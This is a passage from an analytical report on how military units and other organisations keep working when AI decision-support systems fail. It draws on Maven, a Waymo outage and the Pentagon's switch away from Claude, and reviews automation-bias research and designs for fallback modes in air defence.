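The Portuguese bridge teams had enough people to navigate by landmarks, but a headquarters that relies on AI may have too few to do its work manually. If software lets one analyst do the work of ten, a force will usually want to move the other nine to other jobs. When the software stops, the remaining analyst can do about a tenth of the work, however alert and well practised he is.

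### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most striking example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other sensor data, highlights possible targets for analysts, and carries each strike request through the chain of command to the unit that fires. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven, the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in the country's history.

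The comparison is loose. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was exercising, at most with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco studied how the Army built the system, not how well it works, and gives no count of targets, hours or errors for either cell. The two staff figures may also cover different jobs, since Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff, whereas the 20 were the targeting cell itself. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers but are probably not counted in the 20.

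Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco compares staff sizes (2,000 and 20), so the factor of 100 may be the staffing ratio misreported as a gain in speed. Not everyone in the corps thought the system was finished. The corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

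The most important comparison here would be between the same 20 people with and without Maven. Probasco reports no such trial, so any figure for what they could do by hand can only be a calculated estimate.

### How much work is left

If 20 people with Maven produce as much as 2,000 did by hand, then without Maven, 20 people working at the same rate as the 2,000 would produce 1% of that amount. More generally, if a system multiplies each person's output by *m* and the force sizes its staff accordingly, losing the system leaves 1/*m* of the capacity.

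The true figure could be lower than 1%. The staff of 2003 could divide the work among specialists, and 20 people may not include every kind of specialist. Probasco notes that without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate fire have no easy access to satellite images, so they could not begin some of the work. Their skills may also have faded, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*. But the 20 would still have much better ordinary computers than the staff of 2003 had, and they might not need to do every job the 2,000 did.

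Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If one cell of 20 people made all of those decisions, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If the manual method took 100 times as long, each decision would take one person two hours, and the cell would make ten an hour. Simpler backup software would help only if it did most of the manual work.

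| What the 20 people have | Working time per decision | Decisions per hour | Share of full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.2 minutes | 1,000 | 100% |
| Software that does 90% of the manual work | 12 minutes | 100 | 10% |
| Software that does half the manual work | 60 minutes | 20 | 2% |
| Nothing | 120 minutes | 10 | 1% |

Backup software that does half the work leaves the cell with only 2% of its capacity, because the full system had removed 99% of the work. For the same reason, a partial failure can be nearly as bad as a complete one. If Maven could still pass requests along but no longer find objects in images, and searching by eye were half of the manual job, the cell would also be down to about 2%.

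Triage can save much more if some decisions matter far more than others. Suppose the ten most important of the 1,000 account for 20% of the total military value. A cell that knew which ten they were would keep that 20% with 1% of the capacity. But if the software also ranked the targets, somebody must now look through all 1,000. At 30 seconds each, that would take 500 of the 1,200 working minutes the cell has in an hour. The cell would then have time for five or six decisions, worth about 12% of the total value if the ten are equally important.

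Triage suits a targeting cell, which can often leave a target until the next day. An air-defence crew has less choice, because drones arrive whether or not the crew has dealt with them. A targeting cell under pressure could also make as many decisions as before by spending ten minutes on each one that needs two hours. It would then make more errors, which a count of its decisions would not show.

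The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon sometimes worked without part of the system. Probasco reports that operators deliberately disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. In another case, they noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm perform worse and worked with the developers to improve it. This is encouraging evidence that users can detect a partial failure. However, there are no figures for how much slower they were with the algorithms off, and a unit in combat may not have developers available.

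### When every unit needs help at once

A small staff can plan to borrow experts from elsewhere, which works as long as units need help at different times. Suppose two specialists are on duty around the clock to help 50 air-defence batteries with their classifiers. Each battery calls about once a day, and each call takes ten minutes. The calls take up about 500 of the specialists' combined 2,880 minutes a day, so callers seldom wait long.

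If an enemy fools the classifier, which is the same in every battery, and all 50 batteries call at once, the average battery waits two hours for an answer and the last one waits four. To answer everyone within ten minutes, the force would need 25 specialists on duty. Each would have only about 20 minutes of work on a normal day, so budget reviewers would soon cut their posts.

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer the cars' questions but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that a car can reject their advice.

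Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Over the whole period it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as traffic. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

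KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so they probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

The queue also delayed emergency services. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 set a 30-second limit on such waits. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

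The driving software mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo ran short of people to answer the cars' confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and said after the power cut that it was adjusting them to its current scale. A rule that sends doubtful cases to a human takes little staff time with a few machines, but the workload grows with the fleet and can multiply when one event makes many cases doubtful.

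In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity that leaves, because they don't know how often the cars request help on a normal day. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer.

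Waymo told city officials that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Its measures to reduce requests from cars are better documented. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and staff get an alert when requests suddenly rise. A force could similarly reduce calls from its 50 batteries. One message explaining that the classifier is marking attack drones as light aircraft would answer most of them.

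A call for help also has to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A single event can therefore increase the need for help and cut off contact with the people who provide it. An enemy who jams radio links while deceiving a classifier would be trying to do both. A battery under attack could not stop and wait, as the robotaxis could.

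### When the supplier goes

A force can also lose an AI model everywhere if officials or the supplier decide to end its use. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for "all lawful purposes".

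On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's products after a six-month phase-out. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Replacing Claude took most of the year. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir, which supplies Maven, would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's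 Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) says the Pentagon had planned to finish the move by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems.

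Maven therefore changed models in under six months, much faster than Saunders estimated. Either the estimate was too high or the Pentagon shortened the process. Even so, six months is far too long for a unit that loses its model during a battle.

There is little evidence of what staff did in the meantime. One official told Reuters that people were sometimes using tools like Microsoft Excel for jobs Claude had done, such as searching large data sets. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had built to sift data. Some staff delayed switching because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and one agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. Claude also remained in use during the conflict with Iran, despite the blacklisting.

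The episode didn't test sudden loss, because staff had months of notice and many kept the old model until a new one was ready. They also still had Maven itself and lost only a model that helped it sort and analyse information, so the 1% calculation doesn't apply to them.

Nobody has published performance data for any stage of the change, such as how many analyses or targets a unit handled, how long each took, or how many were wrong. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he was defending his own department's policy. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both gave opinions about the models, and neither said how much work a unit got done.

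One official told Vincent that using Claude at home took 20 minutes for work that took four hours on government systems. At that ratio, a team sized for the faster tools would keep about 8% of its capacity if it had to fall back on the slower ones. But this is one person's estimate. The government systems also lacked features such as the ability to build agents, so the gap doesn't measure what Claude alone contributed.

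Another official had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn a new skill. A team that follows this order will seldom find out how much it can finish without AI, so its manager will have no figure to plan with when the AI goes down.

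## Which training and displays help operators catch failures?

Operators who always work with a reliable AI get no practice noticing its failures. The best-supported remedy is to expose trainees to these failures before they come to depend on the AI. Showing operators the data behind the AI's advice also seems to help. A general warning that the AI can fail helps much less, and the AI's own explanations often don't help at all.

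### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people about an aid's failures with also letting them experience some. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that sounded an alarm and named the fault. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

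In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had met failures in training. With only 23 students, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it), apparently because the warned students had learned from the first miss. An air-defence crew could learn the same way, but it might lose the fuel depot the first time it overlooks a failure.

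Experiencing failures made the students check more readings. In the quiet minutes before a fault, students who had experienced failures looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others. An operator who is also handling a busy radio may not have time for a third more checks.

The lesson also did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. A crew whose simulator only drops drones from the screen may therefore still believe a "hostile" label on an airliner, so its training needs examples of each kind of failure.

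In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 44 of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not received one before (20.4%).

It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, 6 of the 22 who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with none of the 22 who had. Among those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of 22 without that experience and 2 of 22 with it followed the wrong advice, which is hardly a difference.

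The samples are too small to show that the effect wore off, and the students' behaviour suggests that it didn't. In the longer session, students who had experienced an early failure kept opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the rest, even after their trust in the aid had largely recovered. But the session lasted only about two hours, so it can't show whether the effect would persist after six months in a battery.

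### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the studies, one of which came out two years before it, so he presumably saw no contradiction.

Much of the conflict disappears if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even after experiencing failures, 18% of Bahner's students overlooked the first missed alarm and 4.5% of Manzey's followed wrong advice. The kind of training also matters. In the successful training, people saw the machine fail, whereas instructions only tell them that it can. Results also depend on the outcome measured. Bahner's training looks very effective at reducing missed alarms but useless at reducing the number of wrong diagnoses accepted. The students were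 also tested within hours of training, on the same simulator, so the experiments don't contradict a claim about professionals in their daily work.

Some warnings work if they tell people when to expect trouble. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave people an aid for simulated air traffic control that failed only once. People detected the failure better if it came when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability. The cyber briefing that seafarers received just before a simulated spoofing attack had a similar effect.

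An operator who is warned that the enemy has started flying drones with false transponders in the north knows when and where to look. A general warning that the classifier may be wrong is true every day, so it gives him no reason to check more today than yesterday. Specific warnings require somebody to know about the threat beforehand, and if a commander issues them every morning, they will soon be no more useful than a general warning.

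### Handing the task back

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does during operation. It may take over tasks when operators are overloaded and return them when the workload drops. Returning a task occasionally could help operators catch failures because they have to look at the raw readings again, and so remember what normal and abnormal ones look like.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the same three jobs as in the 1993 experiments. Everyone began with an automated engine monitor, and after 40 minutes every group was detecting few of its failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been doing badly did this. Both groups detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes than people whose monitor stayed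 automated throughout.

In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) put the improvement at about 66%. That figure comes from the only direct test they found of whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures, and the participants were not professionals.

During the spell by hand, more malfunctions go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 90 of 100 malfunctions and the person catches four of the other ten. Assume for simplicity that 100 malfunctions occur every ten minutes. In ten minutes by hand, the person catches 70, which is 24 fewer than the two would catch together. If he then catches two thirds more of the monitor's misses than before, he gains fewer than three malfunctions every ten minutes. He would need about 90 minutes to make up the loss, more than twice as long as the experiment followed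 people.

Practising by hand on duty makes up for the loss much sooner if the monitor gets worse. If an enemy reduced the monitor to catching 40 malfunctions in 100, the same improvement would mean about 16 more caught every ten minutes, which would make up for the loss in 15 minutes. Practising in a simulator avoids the loss altogether, but it takes the crew off duty.

Research on adaptive automation more broadly is encouraging but hard to interpret. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found a modest benefit for safety and handling failures, of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). An average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. But this category combined failure detection with situation awareness scores, and it sometimes compared adaptive automation with manual work. A comparison with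 manual work doesn't show that the adapting helped, a weakness that O'Hara and Higgins also point out in individual studies. Only two of Johnson's studies tested how well people worked manually afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline in skill.

Timing probably matters as much as the handover itself. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in which switching between levels of automation harmed performance when people were already busy. They also describe one by Kidwell and colleagues, in which people performed better and felt more confident when they decided on the changes themselves than when a drop in their performance triggered the changes. Deciding did add to their workload. Johnson found that changes triggered by performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits.

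For a battery, that favours handing tasks back to operators on quiet nights and never during an attack. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* supports this, arguing that the machine should do less when things are quiet because attention also slips when people have too little to do.

Switching often between automated and manual work may do little harm in itself. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes an experiment in which 24 young adults switched every ten minutes and showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual work. But only six people used each kind of automation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss.

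### Showing the data, the confidence or the reasons

The most encouraging experiment with experienced operators used a display of the traffic itself. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes work by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. All the controllers had the usual radar picture, seen from above, and half also had a side view showing altitudes.

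Both groups performed worse when the aid first failed, but the drop was much smaller for the controllers with the side view. These controllers also did slightly better when the aid was right. Wickens calls what the side view provides "transparency", a term he uses both for explaining what a machine is doing and for showing the data it works from. The side view mainly showed the data, so controllers could see that the recommended climb led into another aircraft without having to understand how the aid had chosen it.

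A confidence display shows the operator the machine's estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), point out that operators usually know only a machine's overall reliability, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They tested a neural-network aid for pilots flying into icing conditions. A display of how the aid's confidence changed over time helped people match their trust to the aid's reliability better than an overall figure did.

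Displaying an aid's confidence helps only if that confidence falls when the aid is wrong. Ice and bad sensor data may well make an aid less certain, but an enemy who designs a drone to look like a light aircraft is trying to make the classifier both wrong and certain. If the deception works, a display reading "friendly, 98%" would be worse than no display.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies published since 2015, concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users, but are often not enough to make their decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to put effort into verifying the advice.

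An explanation is useful to the extent that it looks different when the machine is wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 marks, 10 of them wrong, and gives a convincing reason for 81 of the 90 correct ones. If it also gives a convincing reason for nine of the ten wrong marks, then 90% of the marks with convincing reasons are correct, the same as for all 100 marks. The operator has learned nothing from the explanations, although he probably feels more confident. If it gives a convincing reason for only three of the wrong marks, then 96% of the marks with convincing reasons are correct. More usefully, 7 of the 16 marks with poor reasons are wrong, so he knows which marks to spend his time on.

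Current language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, so their explanations tend not to help an operator spot a wrong one. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) also cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes out frequently doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. The paper describes a study of analysts working with a language model in a live security centre, which recommended showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations, in agreement with the air traffic result. An operator can check "speed 95 knots, height 400 feet, no flight plan", but "light aircraft, because its flight profile is typical" requires him to trust the machine's reason as well as its answer.

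### Independent checks and second opinions

An independent check compares the machine's answer with information from another source. People are more likely to do one if it is easy. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened 98% of the readings they needed when two readings were enough to check a diagnosis. This fell to 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip the interventions. On a busy night, operators will probably skip a check that takes four menus.

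Even an easy check fails if people look without taking anything in, as some students in that experiment may have done. Software can make some comparisons instead, without lapses of attention. For example, it can sound an alarm when an object marked as a light aircraft flies faster than a light aircraft can. The two sources being compared must be independent, unlike those the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm compared.

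Another way to force a check is to hide the machine's answer until operators have given their own. They then have to look at the data, and they notice when the two answers differ. Everyone in the experiments with West Point cadets and civilians answered first, so those experiments can't show whether this order reduced errors. Answering first may also make people stick with their own mistakes, as some of the cadets may have done.

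The main drawback is time. If the air-defence operator needs ten seconds for each of the twenty objects on his screen, he will see the last mark after 200 seconds, when the drone is 40 seconds from the depot. Hiding the marks on two objects chosen at random would take only 20 seconds. That wouldn't protect him from most individual errors, but a sudden rise in disagreements would be a sign that something had changed.

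Conklin and colleagues propose something similar for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer security. Their software would handle routine alerts itself but regularly send some to the sailor, to keep him in practice and stop him from approving everything. They have published the design but no trial of it.

A second crew member helps most when the two operators are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose each operator accepts 40% of the classifier's wrong marks. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept the same wrong mark only 16% of the time. But they look at the same screen, and something on it may mislead them both. If that causes half of each operator's misses and the rest are unrelated, they both accept 25% of the wrong marks, which is still fewer than the 40% one operator would accept alone.

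A second operator can also add nothing if he trusts his colleagues, as the officer who passed on the false altitude on the *Vincennes* did. He would help more if he worked from a different sensor and gave his answer before hearing the first operator's. With eight-hour shifts, adding this second operator would take three more people a day for each battery.

### When suspicion costs too much

Any of these measures can make operators catch more failures simply by making them more suspicious, so a commander also needs to count how many of the classifier's correct marks operators reject. In an invented example, a classifier marks 1,000 objects and gets 20 wrong. One training course makes operators distrust the classifier in general, and another teaches them to recognise the signs of a wrong mark.

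| | Wrong marks caught | Wrong marks accepted | Correct marks rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 8 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| General distrust | 16 | 4 | 98 | 102 |
| Recognising signs | 14 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

A test that included only wrong marks would favour the course in distrust, because operators who take it catch 16 of the 20. But compared with operators who take no course, they catch eight more wrong marks and reject 88 more correct ones. The course is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong mark is more than 11 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may be true when an attack drone is marked "friendly", but it is unlikely when rejecting a mark means firing at an airliner.

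If an enemy deceived the classifier so that 200 of the 1,000 marks were wrong, and the operators behaved as before, those without a course would make 128 errors, those taught to distrust the classifier 120, and those taught to recognise the signs 68. General distrust does less harm when the classifier is wrong more often, but recognising the signs leads to fewer errors at both error rates.

The rates of 18% and 4.5% from the training experiments measure how many students missed a failure, but not how often students with that training rejected good advice. The Duke University experiment with drone operators is more informative because it counted both the real attacks and the false alarms that people identified correctly.

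Too many false alarms can teach operators to ignore a useful aid. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. If the teams chose which alerts to read at random, they would miss about 510 of the roughly 760 real ones each day. On a submarine, some alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. A sailor may reasonably stop reading them and then miss a real intruder.

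Drills carry the same risk if instructors plant errors on a live screen. If most of the wrong marks an operator sees are exercises, he may mistake an enemy deception for another exercise. People in the experiments changed their behaviour after very few failures, two in Bahner's and one in Manzey's. A few varied failures in a simulator, repeated from time to time, are probably better than a steady stream of them on duty.

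### Which measures have the best evidence?

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence that each measure helps people catch failures, not on how much it would help in a battery.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested against deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting failures in training | Two experiments with comparison groups, 111 students in all | No |
| 2. Showing the underlying data | 48 people with air traffic control experience, during a failure of the aid | Partly, with drone operators |
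| 3. Specific, timely warnings | One air traffic experiment, and one with 61 seafarers | Yes, simulated spoofing |
| 4. Handing the task back | One direct test, with non-professionals | No |
| 5. Showing confidence | One experiment with an icing aid | No |
| 6. A second crew member | Little direct evidence, and teams show the bias too | Not as a separate measure |
| 7. Judgement before advice | Military experiments without a comparison group | No |
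| 8. Explanations | A review that found they often don't help | No |

Training with failures ranks only slightly above the side view of air traffic. The evidence for the training comes from clearer comparisons, but only students took part. The side view helped experienced people, but only in one line of research on one task. A commander who cares most about evidence from people like his own crew could reasonably rank the side view first.

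There is little evidence on what helps operators catch deception, and it is weak. All the participants in the Duke experiment could check against the drone's camera picture, so the experiment doesn't show how much the picture helped. The seafarers' experiment did have a comparison group, but the attack came right after the briefing, so it doesn't show whether any benefit lasts.

The failures in the training experiments were also ordinary faults, and the readings that exposed them were always correct. An enemy who learns that crews check the transponder will fake its signal. To prepare crews for this, training would have to include cases where the usual check agrees with the wrong mark and only a less familiar check reveals the error.

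## How can a military system keep working without its AI?

Training and better displays help a crew notice that its AI has failed, but the crew still needs another way to do the job. Which way works depends on what it has lost. Imagine a post where three people guard a fuel depot: a commander who authorises launches, an operator who watches the screen, and a technician who looks after the radio and other equipment. The post has a radar, a camera, a receiver for transponder replies and a missile launcher. A network adds data from neighbouring radars and a field of microphones. The AI classifier runs on a server 200 kilometres away.

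A designer might give the post four modes, so that it falls back in steps instead of going straight from full automation to none.

| Mode | What still works | Who identifies objects | When the post may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | The classifier, with the operator checking | The classifier marks an object hostile and the commander agrees |
| Local | The post's own sensors and a smaller model on its own computer | The smaller model, with the operator checking | As above, if a second sensor also points to an attack |
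| Manual | The post's own sensors | The operator and the technician | Both separately judge the object hostile and the commander agrees |
| Emergency | Eyes, ears and perhaps a voice radio | Whoever sees the object | The object is attacking the post or the depot |

### Losing the link

If the enemy jams the link to the server, the classifier's last marks could easily stay on the screen and look current, so the software should remove them, switch to local mode and announce the change. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver signalled its switch to a fallback mode so faintly that the officers missed it.

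At the post, the announcement should state what the post has lost and who now identifies objects, and it should stay on the main screen until somebody acknowledges it. Hawley and colleagues advise that operators should always know whether they or the computer are responsible for an action. One message is better than several, because mariners who lost GPS in live trials had to work out that a burst of alarms had a single cause. Announcing failures has some experimental support. In a 1968 simulator study, pilots missed fewer autopilot failures when they had a caution light, though this doesn't show how to explain a change between four modes.

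Falling back in steps is compatible with Bainbridge's view that automatic systems should fail obviously, if the software announces each step. She argued against graceful degradation, which engineers often praise, because a gradual decline in performance is hard to notice. Hawley and colleagues repeat her argument. The post should therefore not keep running the full classifier on half its data and display slightly worse marks without warning.

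Extra modes make a system harder to use, though. Four modes allow 12 changes from one mode to another, and six allow 30. Even having two modes, automatic and manual, adds to the training a crew needs. The *McCain*'s crew lost track of who was steering while using a backup mode. The choice of four modes is an engineering judgement.

The local model needs no link, and it may not be much worse than the one on the server. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says small, specialised models can analyse drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model. But a local model goes out of date. The report also describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings,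 and then updates every station remotely. A station that lost its link before an update would keep using the old model.

To get the server back while the jamming continues, the post needs another route. Armed forces commonly plan four: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, or PACE for short. The post's plan might be:

- **Primary:** a buried fibre-optic cable that carries all the sensor data.
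- **Alternate:** a directional radio link that carries nearly as much.
- **Contingency:** a satellite terminal that carries only the tracks of objects near the depot.
- **Emergency:** a voice radio.

The plan has to specify when to switch, for example after 60 seconds of silence, because both ends must move to the same link. It also has to specify what each link can support. Reading out one object's position, height and speed over voice radio takes perhaps six seconds, so twenty objects take two minutes. In that time a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers six kilometres. Voice radio is good enough for a warning or an order to hold fire, but not for sending data to the server for classification.

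Four links are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are unrelated, the post loses all four in one of every 10,000 attacks. But if one of every 50 attacks knocks out a generator that powers all the links, the post loses all four about 200 times as often. A second generator would then help far more than a fifth link.

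Some radios are also harder to jam than others. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone struggled in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies. The company had designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies did little jamming. The German-made Vector drone instead looks for a clear frequency and switches to it.

The server and staff at the far end of the link need a backup too. Lawrence (2026), in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, reports that the US Army moved digital services from one theatre of operations to another for the first time, to support its Middle East hub. The commander responsible said this let people in a crisis concentrate on it. Such a move could protect the post against losing the server or its staff, but not against a jammer beside the depot.

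### Losing the model

The post can also lose the model while the link still works. The model may have crashed, or officials may have withdrawn it because of a security flaw or a dispute with the supplier. The communications plan doesn't help in either case, because there is no working classifier at the other end. The local model helps after a crash. But if the local model is a smaller copy of the withdrawn one, it probably has the same flaw or supplier, and the post must go straight to manual mode.

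A second supplier can fill that gap only if the force has already installed and tested its model and the crew knows how to use it. The Pentagon needed months to move its Maven work from Claude to other models. Suppliers can also share a weakness. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures may misidentify the same decoy, and one legal decision may affect both companies. In an October 2026 article on the court case, Vincent reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling against Anthropic would "threaten all defense contractors". The officials were arguing for one side, but if they are right, having a second supplier provides a less independent backup than it appears to.

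In manual mode, the crew works from speed, height, transponder replies and the camera picture. The software should show these raw readings in the same place in full mode, so that the crew doesn't face an unfamiliar display during an attack. In the air traffic control experiment, a side view helped controllers spot bad advice, which supports showing the readings. The evidence for keeping the layout the same is weaker. Kahn and colleagues draw on case studies of Airbus and Boeing aircraft to recommend keeping designs consistent and clearly explaining any departure to existing users.

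Three people can't do all the classifier's work. If the operator and the technician split twenty objects at ten seconds each, they finish in 100 seconds, but nobody answers the radio. It may be better to have ordinary software, with no AI, list the objects that could reach the depot soonest. If only five of the twenty are heading that way, the operator alone can identify them in 50 seconds. The crew has to practise whichever division of work it uses. Hawley and colleagues warn that automation reduces how often team members deal with one another, so their coordination can decay along with their individual skills.

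The rules on firing change in degraded modes because the evidence is weaker. Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting an attack drone through. In any mode, the commander should then fire only when the chance that an object is hostile exceeds 90%. If 95% of the full classifier's "hostile" marks are right, a mark alone is enough to justify firing. If only 80% of the local model's marks are right, the commander needs further evidence that the object is hostile.

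A second sensor can raise the probability enough to allow firing. An 80% chance that an aircraft is an attack drone means odds of 4 to 1. If the post's microphone picks up an engine sound that is four times as common among attack drones as among other aircraft, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the commander may fire. This works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

An enemy could disarm the post just by jamming it if firing were banned in all the lower modes, though such a ban would be simpler. A lower mode is also dangerous if it keeps the permissions of a higher one. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 because the battery was still in automatic mode when the order came to ready the launchers. The post's software should therefore enforce the firing rules rather than rely on the crew to remember them. These limits are based on engineering judgement and lessons from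 accidents, not on experiments comparing different rules.

### Corrupted data

The following night, the link and the model both work, but attack drones are flying with transponders that falsely identify them as light aircraft. The post stays in full mode because no equipment has failed, and the classifier marks the drones as friendly. Neither the local model nor another radio link helps as long as the crew believes the classifier.

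Software can watch for abnormal inputs. Some are physically impossible, like a sudden jump in position. Others contradict each other, as when the transponder indicates a light aircraft but the microphones pick up the engine of an attack drone. The hardest to catch are inputs that are each plausible but arrive in unusual numbers.

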